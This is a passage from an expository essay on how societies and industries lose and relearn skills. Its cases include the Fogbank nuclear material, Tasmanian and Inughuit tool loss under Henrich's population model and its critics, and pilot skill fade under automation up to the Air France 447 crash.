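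These delays are weaker evidence than they first appear. The Soviet programme also had to build a plutonium industry in a country wrecked by war, and nobody can say how much of the four years was spent relearning skills. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge the Soviet programme's extra burden, and accept that people willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly. Both countries eventually succeeded, so the cases show that documents alone leave a lot of work to do, but not that a lost technology stays lost.

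### Fogbank

American officials had to relearn how to make a classified material, code-named Fogbank, that is used in some American nuclear warheads. Their own agency had made it in the 1980s, but the United States then shut the production plant and dismantled nearly all of it. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, began a programme to refurbish one type and needed a fresh supply.

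According to *Nuclear Weapons* (2009), a report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, the problem arose because the weapons agency had kept few records of how Fogbank was made, and almost all the staff who understood production had retired or left. Managers recognised the danger and made a sensible plan to build a new plant early enough to allow two years for relearning the process, practise in a small surviving pilot plant in the meantime, and develop a substitute material in case they could not make Fogbank.

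They carried out none of the three parts properly. The new plant opened about a year late, partly because of an argument over safety rules. The pilot plant did less work than planned because the agency moved its money to other programmes. Managers dropped the substitute early because they had made Fogbank before and were confident they could make it again. Yet the agency's review of an earlier warhead programme had warned managers not to assume they could repeat something just because they had done it before.

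In March 2007 staff found problems in the final batches. An emergency effort named "Code Blue" failed to solve them in time, and the first refurbished warhead, due that September, was a year late. The problems with Fogbank cost 69 million dollars. The agency spent 22 million fixing production, 23 million on the substitute, which it had now revived, and 24 million keeping the idle assembly plant and its technicians ready to start.

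*Fogbank: Lost Knowledge Regained*, a 2009 article in a Los Alamos National Laboratory journal, explained the faulty batches. According to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes*, staff reconstructed the process from historical records, but the new material was purer than the old. An impurity in the old material had been essential, so they had to change the process to restore it.

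If the original workers never realised that the impurity mattered, they could not have told anyone about it or written it down. This complicates the usual account, in which experts retire and take their secrets with them. The workers did not need to know why the process worked, because they would have preserved the impurity anyway by keeping the same plant, ingredients and habits. A long stop in production is dangerous partly because the people who restart it must decide which features of the old process they can safely change.

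The role of lost skill in the delay became a political argument. The Los Angeles Times' *Nuclear weapon retrofit falters* reported that the plant had failed over several years to duplicate the material, while an agency spokesman denied that the agency had lost crucial skills. The agency insisted in a statement, reproduced in the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *NNSA FAQ on FOGBANK* (2009), that it had never forgotten the recipe, but it conceded that retirements had complicated the work. The Center itself blamed bad management. Nuclear Watch New Mexico's *Curating the Stockpile* adds that advocates of an entirely new warhead had cited the episode as a reason to build one, and concludes that restoring production only required putting some emphasis on it.

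The dates partly support both sides. The new plant opened around March 2006, and the agency reports successful production from spring 2008, so relearning took about two years, as long as the planners had allowed. Those two years were needed because the knowledge had been lost, but the warheads were late mostly because the plant opened late.

Fogbank is a fairly reassuring case because the consequences were limited. The overrun was roughly 2 per cent of the programme's 2009 budget of about 3.1 billion dollars, and the Navy kept the old warheads in service while it waited, replacing some ageing parts. But the agency was recovering only one material, and it had money, national laboratories and a working industrial economy to draw on. A country trying to restart fifty such processes after a disaster would have to divide its experts among them, and some processes would need the products of others.

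GAO's *Nuclear Weapons* (2020) found that a later warhead programme again faced risks from reviving dormant production. Los Alamos National Laboratory now has a research centre devoted to preserving weapons knowledge. But an archive can keep only what people thought worth recording, and in Fogbank's case they might not have recorded the impurity.

### Forgetting while production continues

A factory can lose some of its skill without closing. *Learning and Forgetting* (Benkard 2000) examines Lockheed's production of the L-1011 TriStar, a wide-bodied airliner. Aircraft makers had long known that each plane takes fewer hours of work than the one before. At Lockheed, the hours per plane fell steeply at first but rose again after sales slumped. Annual deliveries fell from about 40 in the early 1970s to fewer than a dozen by 1978.

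Benkard explained the rise with a model in which a firm gains experience each month from the planes it builds and loses a fraction of the experience it already had. Benkard estimated the loss at about 4 per cent a month. At that rate, a firm with the experience of 100 planes would have the equivalent of 61 left after a year without production (100 × 0.96¹² ≈ 61).

A firm that keeps building planes loses less, because each new plane adds to its stock of experience. To keep the stock at 100 planes, it must build four a month to replace the 4 per cent it loses. If orders fall to one a month, the stock drifts down towards 25, where a 4 per cent loss equals one plane. By an old industry rule of thumb, each doubling of experience cuts the labour per plane by a fifth. Going from 100 to 25 halves experience twice, so each plane would eventually take about 56 per cent more labour (1/0.8² ≈ 1.56).

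Layoffs and reshuffling probably caused much of the extra work at Lockheed, by putting people in unfamiliar jobs and breaking up teams. Individual workers may not have forgotten anything. Some of the extra work also came from a new version of the aircraft, because experience with the older one only partly carried over.

Results have differed at other factories. Researchers who studied American shipyards in the Second World War also found that experience faded, but they could not link the loss to hiring and firing. A study of a production line that handled many product variations found no fading. Benkard's 39 per cent therefore describes one manufacturer in a bad decade. It also does not directly measure the chance of losing a product altogether, because Lockheed could still build the TriStar throughout, although it needed more hours to do so.

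### Whether divided work dulls the worker

Smith also worried about what the division of labor does to individual workers. In Book V of *The Wealth of Nations*, he argued that someone who spends a lifetime on a few simple operations never has to solve problems, and so loses the habit of thinking and becomes about as "stupid and ignorant" as a person can be. He contrasted this with societies of hunters and shepherds, where varied work forces everyone to be inventive.

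Smith's fear is relevant to emergencies, when people have to improvise. It is also in tension with his earlier claim that workers who concentrate on one operation tend to invent machines for it, though he may have had different jobs or career stages in mind for each. His remedy was public schooling for the children of the poor, a proposal that *Adam Smith on Public Provision of Education* examines.

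Smith offered no measurements, but later researchers found some support for a much milder version of his claim that simple, repetitive work dulls the mind. Kohn and Schooler (1978), in *The Reciprocal Effects of the Substantive Complexity of Work and Intellectual Flexibility*, followed American men over ten years. Men in more complex jobs became somewhat more flexible thinkers, and flexible thinkers also moved into more complex jobs. The effect of the work was modest compared with that of the men's initial flexibility.

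### Managers, skill and control

Harry Braverman, an American metalworker turned publisher, argued in *Labor and Monopoly Capital* (1974) that the loss of skill had a political cause. In a review titled *Labour and Monopoly Capital*, Coombs writes that Braverman began with a puzzle: many writers said that automation demanded more training and skill, while others described work that was becoming more subdivided and mindless.

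Braverman argued that managers split planning from doing. They studied how skilled workers did a job, moved that knowledge into an office and gave the workers instructions to follow. Narrow tasks are cheaper because less-trained people can do them, and workers who no longer understand the whole job find it harder to resist orders or bargain over pay. One of his examples was machine tools run by coded programs. Skilled machinists could have learnt to write the programs, but firms often gave that work to office staff and hired lower-paid workers to load the metal.

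The book started an argument among sociologists that continues today. *Continuity and Change in Labor Process Analysis* notes that the debate became heated enough to earn the name "Bravermania", and Anderson, Ling and Brophy's *Harry Braverman's Labor and Monopoly Capital Fifty Years On* still defends the tradition that grew from the book. Attewell's *The Deskilling Controversy* (1987) attacked the thesis on its theory, evidence and methods. Other critics pointed out that managers often leave skilled people alone because they get better work that way. *Labor and Capital in the Twenty-First Century* (2014) calls the book vital but argues that it overlooked limits to deskilling, such as the difficulty of standardising services.

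The evidence is mostly against Braverman's thesis as a claim about the average job. Studies using independent ratings of the skills that American occupations require mostly found a modest rise in skill. Work later shifted from routine tasks toward solving unfamiliar problems and dealing with people, and *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (Autor, Levy and Murnane, 2003) attributes part of this shift to computers taking over routine tasks. Such measures can miss changes in an occupation whose official description stays the same, but they do not suggest a general fall in skill.

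The evidence better supports Braverman's claim about workers' control over their work. *Changing Patterns of Task Discretion in Britain* (Gallie, Felstead and Green, 2004) found that British employees had less say over how they did their work at the start of the 2000s than a decade earlier, even though skill levels had risen.

Average skill can also rise while particular skills are lost. If a town replaces its last 20 toolmakers with 20 software engineers whose jobs require longer training, its average skill level rises even though it can no longer make tools. The evidence against Braverman is encouraging about most workers' jobs, but a government cannot use it to find out whether anyone can still make a part for the water pumps.

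### Reliance on professionals

Ivan Illich, an Austrian-born priest and social critic, argued in *Tools for Conviviality* (1973) and *Disabling Professions* (1977) that professionals meet people's needs but also make them dependent. They define what counts as a problem, persuade the public that only they can solve it and obtain laws that keep everyone else out. People then lose the ability to do things their grandparents did, such as nursing the sick at home, burying their dead or building a house.

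Illich used the term "radical monopoly" for the point at which an industry or profession leaves people no practical way to manage without it. Cars were a leading example. Once planners have spread a city out to suit drivers, residents can walk as well as ever but can no longer get to work that way. Making that possible again would mean rebuilding streets, which takes much longer than retraining a person.

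This argument tends to overstate what laypeople could do before. Home nursing did little against diphtheria, and many owner-built houses burned or leaked. Illich's low opinion of medicine's achievements is especially hard to reconcile with vaccines and antibiotics. Professionals can also add to lay competence. In the 1980s the Bangladeshi charity BRAC sent workers to some 12 million households to teach mothers to mix a solution of water, salt and sugar for children with diarrhoea. Doctors had developed the treatment, which families could then give without a doctor.

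Illich was right that rules can prevent the practice people need to maintain a skill. A law that allows only licensed electricians to alter household wiring prevents fires in ordinary years, but it also means fewer people have ever done the job. In an emergency, a government could suspend the law immediately, but it would still have to find people who knew how to do the wiring.

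## Tools lost in Tasmania and among the Polar Inuit

A society without outside contact can learn only from its own members, so it cannot make up for lost skills by hiring people from abroad. Anthropologists have described two such societies that seem to have lost useful tools. Rising seas cut Tasmania off from the Australian mainland, and over thousands of years the range of tools there appears to have shrunk. In north-west Greenland, a small Inuit group went without kayaks, bows and fish spears until visitors taught them to make these again. Researchers commonly cite both cases as evidence that a society needs a minimum number of people to keep a difficult skill, although archaeologists disagree about what happened in Tasmania.

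### The Tasmanian evidence

People walked to Tasmania from Australia more than 30,000 years ago and lived there through the last ice age. Between 12,000 and 10,000 years ago the sea covered the land bridge, leaving a strait about 200 kilometres wide. There is no sign that anyone crossed it until European ships arrived.

British colonists took Tasmania in the nineteenth century, and violence and disease killed most of its Aboriginal people. Officials and textbook writers then wrongly declared them extinct. Their descendants are a community today, and women in some families still string shell necklaces as their ancestors did. Colonists wrote many of the outside accounts of the older tools. One of them, George Augustus Robinson, kept detailed diaries while removing Aboriginal people from their land.

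The argument that Tasmanians lost tools comes from *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (Henrich, 2004), which draws heavily on excavations by the archaeologist Rhys Jones. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians used about two dozen kinds of tool. Their neighbours across Bass Strait had nearly all of these and hundreds more, including nets, boomerangs and spear-throwers. This difference alone does not prove that Tasmanians lost tools, because mainlanders may have invented some of theirs after Tasmania became an island, and Henrich accepts that Tasmanians may never have had them.

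Excavated bone tools are better evidence. At Rocky Cape, on the north coast, the ratio of stone tools to bone tools rose from three to one 7,000 years ago to fifteen to one 4,000 years ago. By about 3,500 years ago, bone tools had disappeared. Some were probably used to make fitted clothing, so Henrich suggests that warm clothes disappeared too. When Europeans arrived, Tasmanians wore wallaby skins over their shoulders and spread grease and ochre on their bodies, while people in southern Australia wore possum-skin cloaks.

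Fish bones also vanish from the sites around 3,800 years ago, and early visitors reported that Tasmanians refused fish in disgust. Jones concluded that people had given up a major food. Another archaeologist, Everett Bassett, has argued that the older fish bones came from the stomachs of butchered seals, which would mean that the Tasmanians had not been fishing in the first place. Henrich replies that seal bones continue in the later layers while fish bones do not, but adds that the argument does not depend on fishing.

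Some researchers think that Tasmanians dropped these things for good reasons, for instance because seals and seabirds were a better source of food than fish. Henrich responds by comparing Tasmanians with the Ona and Yahgan of Tierra del Fuego, at the tip of South America. They lived on a similar coast in a colder climate, and they used fishing nets, barbed spears, sewn bark canoes and bone-tipped arrows. Making one of these arrows took fourteen steps and seven tools. Fuegians outnumbered Tasmanians by at least two to one and were in touch with larger groups to the north. The comparison shows that such tools were useful on a cold coast, but it doesn't show that Tasmanians went hungry without them.

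### The Polar Inuit

The Inughuit, whom outsiders long called the Polar Inuit, live in the far north-west of Greenland. In the nineteenth century there were fewer than two hundred of them, and ice separated them from other Inuit. According to their oral history, an epidemic in the 1820s killed many of the older people who knew how to make the most difficult equipment. The survivors had no kayaks, bows and arrows, or leisters (pronged fishing spears). They could still hunt seals and walrus from the ice, but they could no longer hunt on open water and had great difficulty taking caribou or Arctic char.

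In the early 1860s, a party of Inuit from Baffin Island, led by Qitdlarssuaq, reached the Polar Inuit after a journey of several years and taught them to make all three again. The anthropologists Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and Joseph Henrich retell the story in *The Cultural Niche* (2011) and cite the shape of the new kayaks as evidence that the skill came from the visitors. The kayaks were broad like those of Baffin Island, unlike the slim ones of West Greenland.

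The dates are less certain than most retellings suggest. John Ross, a British naval officer who met the Inughuit in 1818, reported that they had no boats. If Ross was right, the kayak disappeared before the epidemic, perhaps during colder centuries when there was less open water to use it on. Driftwood for frames was also scarce. There is better evidence for the recovery than for the cause of the loss. The Inughuit needed kayaks and had skilled makers of sledges and harpoons, but they went without kayaks for decades, then learnt to build them within a few years of meeting someone who knew how.

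Similar losses occurred in the Pacific. Henrich cites the anthropologist W. H. R. Rivers, who in 1912 described the Torres Islands, in what is now Vanuatu. The islanders' ancestors must have arrived in seaworthy canoes, but by Rivers's time the islanders had only bamboo rafts, which were too flimsy for travel beyond the island group. People in the nearby Banks Islands had also stopped making canoes. By the middle of the nineteenth century some were slowly relearning the craft, though their boats were still cruder than the old ones. Rivers found no shortage of timber in either place.

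### Henrich's model

Henrich explains the loss of tools in Tasmania by population size. Learners try to copy whoever is best at a skill and usually fall short, but occasionally one does better than the teacher through luck or a good idea. This happens more often when there are more learners, so a large group can make up for its copying errors while a small one may not. The explanation does not assume that Tasmanians were less able than people elsewhere.

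Let *z* be a person's level of skill. A learner who copies the best practitioner ends up with a skill drawn at random from a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve with a long tail on the high side. The curve peaks at α below the teacher's skill, so α is the loss in the most common outcome. The spread of outcomes is β. The long upper tail raises the average above the peak by βε, where ε is a constant of about 0.577, so the average learner ends up α − βε below the teacher.

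The teacher, however, began above the average. If *N* people vary in skill with the same spread, the best of them should exceed the average by about β ln *N*, where ln is the natural logarithm. Subtracting the copying loss from this head start gives the change in average skill from one generation to the next:

Δz̄ = β ln *N* − (α − βε) = −α + β(ε + ln *N*)

Average skill rises if the result is positive and falls if it is negative. Setting it to zero gives the number of people at which the skill just holds steady:

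*N*\* = exp(α/β − ε)

The ratio α/β measures how hard a skill is to pass on. The threshold is about 1,670 people when the ratio is 8 and about 4,550 when it is 9, because each extra unit multiplies the threshold by about 2.7. A modest increase in difficulty can thus raise the threshold above the population of a small society.

Suppose β is 1 and the number of people who share a skill falls from 4,000 to 1,000. For a hard skill with α = 8, average skill had been rising by 0.87 a generation and now falls by 0.52. For an easier skill with α = 5, average skill still rises, but by 2.48 a generation instead of 3.87. This could explain why Tasmanian stone tools became somewhat finer during the same millennia in which bone tools disappeared. It could also explain why lost tools stayed lost. Individuals may have reinvented them many times, but with so few people copying, each improvement would have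 faded.

Henrich estimated *N* for Tasmania from a population of about 4,000. He left out children and assumed that men and women learnt different skills, which gives about 1,000 people, or 800 without the oldest. On those figures, any skill with a ratio above roughly 7.3 to 7.5 would have declined. But nobody has measured the ratio for a bone tool or a fishing net, so the model shows only that isolation could have caused the losses.

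The Inughuit case fits Henrich's equation less well. In the equation, the Tasmanians lose skill gradually because learners copy imperfectly, whereas the epidemic, if the oral history is right, killed the people others would have learned from all at once. Any society would lose a skill if all its practitioners died, but a small society is much more likely to have only a handful of practitioners.

### Who copies whom

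The anthropologist Dwight Read objected early on that some small populations maintain very complex technology, as *Population thinking and natural selection in dual-inheritance theory* notes. Arctic hunting groups of a few hundred people, for example, have had some of the most elaborate hunting equipment known. *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (Vaesen, Collard and colleagues, 2016) sets out the fullest case against Henrich.

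Vaesen and colleagues first questioned whether everyone copies the best practitioner. In many small societies, people say they learnt most of their skills from a parent. The team's simulations show no link between population size and skill if children copy only their parents or copy whatever most people do. If children copy at random, the link appears only within a certain range of population sizes.

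Henrich had partly anticipated this. If learners copy the best practitioner only a fraction *p* of the time and otherwise copy their parents, the right-hand side of the equation is multiplied by *p*. This slows change but leaves the threshold the same, and the population effect vanishes only if *p* is zero. Henrich, Boyd and colleagues argue in their reply, *Understanding cumulative cultural evolution*, that it never is. Children learn the basics at home and later turn to someone better where skill varies a lot. The Aka of the Congo Basin mostly name a parent when asked who taught them, but young Aka men also learn from great elephant hunters.

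The assumed distribution of skill is more of a problem. *Cumulative Cultural Evolution and Demography* reports Bentley and O'Brien's suggestion that the result may depend on assuming that skill follows a Gumbel distribution instead of an ordinary bell curve. Extra people help much less under a bell curve. Going from 1,000 people to 4,000 raises the most skilled person's expected lead over the average by about 1.1 standard deviations with a Gumbel distribution, but by only about 0.4 with a bell curve.

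Henrich and colleagues cite the anthropologist Adrian Bell, who followed women in Tonga learning an unfamiliar weaving technique and found that their skills followed a Gumbel distribution, as the model assumes. Bell also estimated α and β from the results and concluded that the skill could plausibly decline if the instructors were not good enough. Tongans had lost this technique after European contact, and weavers began to reconstruct it from a tattered specimen in a museum. The study covers only one craft, so the distribution may differ in others, but it is one of the few cases where anyone has measured the quantities in the model.

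Vaesen and colleagues also doubt that a drop in skill leads people to abandon a tool. A village that loses some of its best net-fishers might catch 90 fish a day instead of 100. The villagers could keep using nets, practise more or trade for what they lack, and with fewer people to feed they might not need the other ten fish. Henrich and colleagues respond that many tools are useless if one part is wrong, such as a well-shaped bow without a sound string. Both are right about some tools, since a poor net still catches fish but a leaking kayak can kill its owner.

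### Does population size predict tools?

Vaesen and colleagues argue that bone points are the only artefacts people in Tasmania are known to have stopped making, and that they were easy to make, by breaking a long bone and rubbing the end on a rough stone. After they stopped making the points, Tasmanians made harder things, including woven baskets, bark canoes and pierced-shell necklaces, and taught one another long songs and dances. If isolation had removed the hardest skills first, as Henrich's model predicts, Tasmanians should have lost these skills before they lost bone points.

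This is a strong objection, and Henrich and colleagues have not fully met it. They left Tasmania for a separate paper, remarking only that one has to consider everything the bone tools were used for. A simple awl might have belonged to a difficult craft such as tailoring, but that brings the argument back to the clothing, which has not survived. The two sides even describe the same canoes differently: Vaesen and colleagues call them seaworthy, and Henrich calls them crude rafts that women sometimes had to swim beside and pull. (In 2007 Aboriginal men in Tasmania built a full-sized bark canoe, working from old models and drawings. Colonisation had interrupted that craft, not the rising sea.)

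Comparisons between societies have given mixed results on whether larger populations have more complex tools. Vaesen and colleagues found eight studies that tested population size alongside another possible cause, such as the risk of food shortage. Two found this link, and six did not. One of the two, *Population Size and Cultural Evolution in Nonindustrial Food-Producing Societies* (Collard, Ruttle and colleagues, 2013), examined 40 groups of farmers and herders. The other covered ten island and coastal groups in Oceania.

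Henrich and colleagues think most of the negative studies used the wrong population. *N* in the model is the number of people who learn from one another, which can be far larger than a local census. Many of the Californian groups in those studies traded, intermarried and shared a shell currency. Several studies also reused much of the same data, and the population figures were poor. One source gave the North Foothills Yokuts 360 people and another gave them 3,900.

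Their point about contact is also a reply to Read, because a small Arctic band may belong to a large network. *Insights into drivers of mobility and cultural dynamics of African hunter–gatherers* supports it with a simulation in which exchange between camps let sparse populations keep complex traits. But past contact is hard to measure, and if researchers can explain any small group's complex tools by hidden contacts, no evidence could count against the theory. Islands make fairer tests because the sea limits contact, and Henrich and colleagues single out the Oceanian study for its care on this point. The Tiwi, some 5,500 people on two islands off northern Australia, had little contact with the mainland, and their food-getting tools were about as simple as Tasmania's.

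The result also depends on what counts as complex. Henrich's model concerns skills that are hard to copy. In *Complexity and Demographic Explanations of Cumulative Culture*, Querbes, Vaesen and Houkes (2014) defined complexity by how much a thing's parts depend on one another, and found that population size mattered much less under this definition.

### Group size in the laboratory

Experimenters, unlike archaeologists, can set the number of people who learn from one another. In 2013, Maxime Derex and colleagues did this with a computer game played in groups of 2, 4, 8 or 16. Players earned points by making either a simple arrowhead or a complicated fishing net, which earned more points but was easier to get wrong. They first saw how to make both, and could then see how well others in their group had done and choose whom to copy. Larger groups kept more of the original knowledge and improved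 on it more often. Small groups were much more likely to lose the ability to make the net and fall back on the arrowhead.

In a study published soon afterwards, Michael Muthukrishna and colleagues passed skills down chains of ten "generations" of students. In one experiment, newcomers had to recreate a complicated picture with unfamiliar image-editing software. Those who could learn from five people in the previous generation became much better over time than those with only one teacher. In a second experiment, the researchers trained the first generation to tie a set of climbing knots. Skill then declined in both conditions, but it declined less where learners had five people to copy.

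Another experiment found the opposite. In *Increasing population size can inhibit cumulative cultural evolution*, participants folded paper planes after seeing the work of one, two or four predecessors. Flight distance improved over the generations only when participants saw one predecessor's work. The researchers suspect that seeing several planes at once overloaded people's memory, so they copied none of them well. But those with one predecessor did no better than people who practised alone, which suggests that trial and error was enough for this task.

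Extra teachers therefore seem to help when a task is too hard to work out alone and learners can tell whose work is best. The experiments cannot confirm Henrich's thresholds, which involve hundreds or thousands of people over many generations. The largest group in Derex's game had sixteen members, and players did not rely on the net for food.

### Counting practitioners in a specialised society

A modern country's population is in the millions, far above any threshold worked out here, but most of its people have never tried to make a net or fire a kiln. Vaesen and colleagues point out that specialisation limits the possible teachers of a skill to its specialists. They also expect specialisation to make a society's tools more complex, because specialists have more time to practise.

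Ben-Oren, Kolodny and Creanza (2023), in *Cultural specialization as a double-edged sword*, modelled both effects. They divided a population into guilds that share no tools. Each guild invents and loses tools by chance, and smaller guilds are more likely to lose them. In Henrich's model, skill instead fades through imperfect copying, but *N* matters in both. In this model, *N* is the size of the guild. Populations of 250 or fewer had more tools when everyone belonged to a single guild, while those of 500 or more had more when they specialised.

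Small guilds were very unstable. Over a long run of the model, a guild of ten people had at most 12 tools and sometimes none. A guild of a hundred had between 306 and 395. The size of the total population didn't affect this, because nobody outside the guild knew its tools.

Henrich and colleagues cite a possible archaeological example from Valentine Roux's work on potters in the ancient Levant. A few specialists, who worked only for the elite, shaped coils of clay on a wheel, which was faster than building pots by hand. The technique disappeared when upheavals brought down their patrons, first in the fifth millennium BCE and again in the third, although ordinary potters kept working. It lasted only once many more potters had learnt it.

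Applying Henrich's threshold to a modern trade is an inference that goes beyond these sources. If a country has 60 million people and 500 of them practise a certain craft, *N* for that craft would be about 500, or somewhat more if they also learn from colleagues abroad. According to the equation, 500 people can sustain a skill with a difficulty ratio of up to about 6.8, compared with about 7.5 for 1,000 people. Because the equation uses the logarithm of *N*, halving the number of practitioners always lowers skill by the same amount per generation, whether the number falls from 100,000 to 50,000 or from 10 to 5, but a smaller trade can be halved far fewer times before nobody practises it.

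The thresholds should not be applied unchanged to present-day crafts. Schools, drawings, films and measuring instruments all reduce how much skill is lost when learners copy others, and full-time specialists practise more than a hunter who makes a few arrows a year. Five hundred well-trained people may be more than enough to sustain a documented craft. The count should still leave out people who are qualified but no longer do the work, since an apprentice cannot learn much by watching them.

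## Pilots and navigators who rely on automatic systems

Airline pilots now spend most of each flight supervising an autopilot and a navigation computer, and they may go months without doing parts of the job by hand. Those skills could therefore be lost even though there are hundreds of thousands of licensed, working pilots and a steady supply of recruits. Airlines test crews in simulators and governments investigate crashes in detail, so the evidence about unused skills is better in aviation than in most trades.

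### Bainbridge's argument

The best-known account of the problem is *Ironies of Automation* by Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist who wrote mainly about chemical plants and similar factories. Bainbridge pointed out that engineers leave the operator with whatever tasks they cannot work out how to automate. The operator has to watch a machine that usually works and take over when it fails.

Taking over from an automatic system can be harder than doing the job by hand all along. An experienced operator can raise the temperature of a process smoothly with a few adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects and overshoots again. Physical skills get worse without use, especially the sense of how far to move a control and when, so after years of watching the system run, an experienced operator may perform like a beginner. The operator will have to take over when something has already gone wrong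 and the plant needs unusual handling, and will know less about what the plant is doing than someone who had been running it by hand. In manually run plants, operators would arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process, but an operator responding to an alarm doesn't have that time.

Telling operators to watch more carefully does not help much. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people could not keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a display where almost nothing happened. People also check a machine less because it usually works, a related habit that researchers call *automation complacency*.

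Bainbridge also reported a concern that the first supervisors of automated plants, who had once run them by hand, were "riding on their skills". Later operators would not have those skills. An automated system may therefore be at its safest in its early years, while the people standing by still remember the work. It also follows that the most reliable systems may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge suggested a spell of manual control in every shift, or simulator practice where that was impractical, but warned that nobody can simulate a fault that nobody has foreseen. (At one plant the operators apparently agreed about the manual control. Managers had to stay through the night shift to stop them switching the automatic system off.)

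### Sixteen pilots in a simulator

Bainbridge offered few measurements. Three decades later, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots in a NASA simulator. The pilots had flown 17,844 hours on average, nearly three-quarters of them in aircraft with a flight management computer, which stores the route and tracks the aircraft along it. They flew an arrival, an approach and a "missed approach", in which the pilot abandons the landing and climbs away. The researchers varied how much automation the pilots could use. A second pilot working for the researchers carried out orders but volunteered no advice.

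The pilots' hand-flying held up well, although only two of them said they ever practised without either the autopilot or the flight director, a display that shows the pilot how to move the controls. During the arrival they strayed more than 10 knots from an assigned speed on 7 of 48 occasions without these aids and on 4 of 48 with full automation, a difference that could be due to chance. However, these deviations averaged 42 knots by hand and 17 knots with full automation.

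The pilots had much more trouble when the researchers took away the navigation computer and its map. They then had to use VOR, a system of ground radio beacons that none of them still practised with. All but one could tune a beacon, and all but one could fly to it, so they still knew how to work the equipment. But they struggled to keep track of where they were and what came next. Four pilots missed descents they had just read aloud from the chart. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, three went below the minimum altitude, and six failed to fly the correct heading afterwards. Only one pilot made none of these errors.

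The researchers also secretly disabled the system that reports instrument faults, then made instruments fail. Every pilot noticed when the altimeter began to lag, but only 11 compared it with the other altimeters in the cockpit, and 12 followed the faulty one away from their assigned altitude. In the hardest test, the researchers blocked the probes that measure airspeed. All but one of the pilots followed the false readings until they set off the stall warning. A wing stalls, or loses much of its lift, when it meets the air at too steep an angle. Fourteen pilots correctly lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added power. Half of the 16 set off the warning four or more times.

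During the flights, the researchers asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors, and the correlation of 0.56 accounts for about 30 per cent of the variation in errors between pilots. Casner and colleagues suggest that pilots keep their mental skills by following along while the computer navigates. The result fits that idea, but it could also arise if less conscientious pilots both daydream more and navigate worse.

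Nobody had tested these pilots before they moved to automated aircraft, so the study does not directly show that their skills declined. Casner and colleagues infer the decline from the pilots' accounts of their early training and from a 1971 experiment by Mengelkoch and others, in which trained pilots stopped flying for four months. The pilots in that experiment kept their hand-eye skills, but their grasp of procedures deteriorated significantly.

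### How fast unused skills fade

Psychologists have run hundreds of similar experiments on other tasks. To combine studies that score performance in different ways, they convert each loss to an effect size, which is the fall in the average score divided by the standard deviation (a measure of how much individuals' scores vary). An effect size of 1 means that the average score has fallen to a level that about five-sixths of people exceeded at the end of training.

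*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles. Skills had barely declined immediately after training, but had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations after more than a year without use. People kept physical skills better than cognitive ones, as Casner's pilots did. But 88 per cent of the results came from laboratories, where people often learn artificial tasks they have no reason to care about.

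*Procedural skill retention and decay* (Tatel and Ackerman, 2025) covers 1,344 effect sizes from 457 reports on skills that involve movement. Accuracy fell by 0.08 standard deviations for each month without practice, and speed fell by 0.06. People lost half the accuracy they had gained in training after about six and a half months, and half the speed they had gained after 13 months. A trainee whose accuracy score had risen from 40 to 80 would be back at 60 in a little over half a year.

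These long-range estimates depend on a minority of the studies. Nearly half of the intervals without practice lasted a week or less, according to *A Meta-Analytic Investigation of Procedural Skill Retention and Decay* (Tatel, 2023), the dissertation behind the paper. The true losses may be larger, because people often relearn part of a skill during testing. However, people stayed more accurate at real-world skills than at laboratory ones, and occasional practice slowed the loss of accuracy.

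Both analyses mainly describe people who learn a skill and then stop practising it. A captain with nearly 18,000 hours, by contrast, has practised far beyond basic competence and still flies by hand now and then. Arthur and colleagues say that such overlearning is apparently the most important single influence on how well people retain a skill. Recruits who go straight to automated aircraft will have less of this protection. Casner and colleagues warn that their findings may no longer hold if airlines reduce basic training in hand-flying. Bainbridge reported the same worry about the second generation of plant operators.

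### Air France 447

The final report on the loss of Air France flight 447, by France's air accident investigator, the BEA, describes a more complicated failure than pilots forgetting how to fly. Writers on automation often cite the crash as proof that pilots do forget, and *Cognitive Debt*, an anonymous paper on AI and thinking, treats it as a case of proficiency eroded by reliance on automation.

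On 1 June 2009 the flight, an Airbus A330, was crossing the Atlantic at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris. The captain had gone to rest and left two co-pilots in the cockpit. Shortly after ten past two in the morning, ice crystals probably blocked the airspeed probes. The readings no longer agreed, so the autopilot disconnected. The aircraft also lost the automatic protection that normally prevents a pilot from stalling it.

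The aircraft had been flying steadily, and the left airspeed display recovered after 29 seconds. But the co-pilot at the controls pulled the nose up sharply. The aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and stalled within about a minute. The stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither co-pilot mentioned it. The captain returned about a minute and a half after the autopilot disconnected, but he did not identify the stall either. The aircraft hit the sea less than three minutes later, killing all 228 people on board.

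Poor flying skill clearly played a part. Pilots learn to recover from a stall in their first few hours of training. An internal Air France review in 2006 had found that long-haul and newly trained pilots sometimes handled aircraft poorly and that general aeronautical knowledge had noticeably declined.

However, the co-pilots had never trained in flying by hand at high altitude, or in the procedure for unreliable airspeed there. The autopilot normally flies the cruise, and the rules did not require this training. Never-skilling therefore describes this part of the failure better than deskilling. Their recent simulator exercise on unreliable airspeed had been set at take-off, and the BEA thinks the pilot may have been holding a nose-up angle he had memorised for stall warnings at take-off.

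The cockpit's design made the crew's task harder. It displayed no clear message that the airspeed readings disagreed. The flight director disappeared and reappeared several times, and at one point it indicated that the nose should go up. The stall warning also stopped whenever the measured speed dropped below 60 knots, because the computers then rejected the readings that triggered it. When the pilot pushed the nose down, the speed readings became valid again and the warning restarted, as if he had done something wrong.

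Airbus and Air France already knew that these probes could ice up. Air France had decided to replace them and had received the first new ones six days before the crash. Crews who had earlier lost their airspeed readings in cruise had not applied the emergency manoeuvre either. But in the cases that Air France had identified, the nose never rose above 7 degrees, whereas on Flight 447 it reached 11 degrees within seconds and later 16. If those crews had received much the same training, gaps in that training cannot fully explain the crash.

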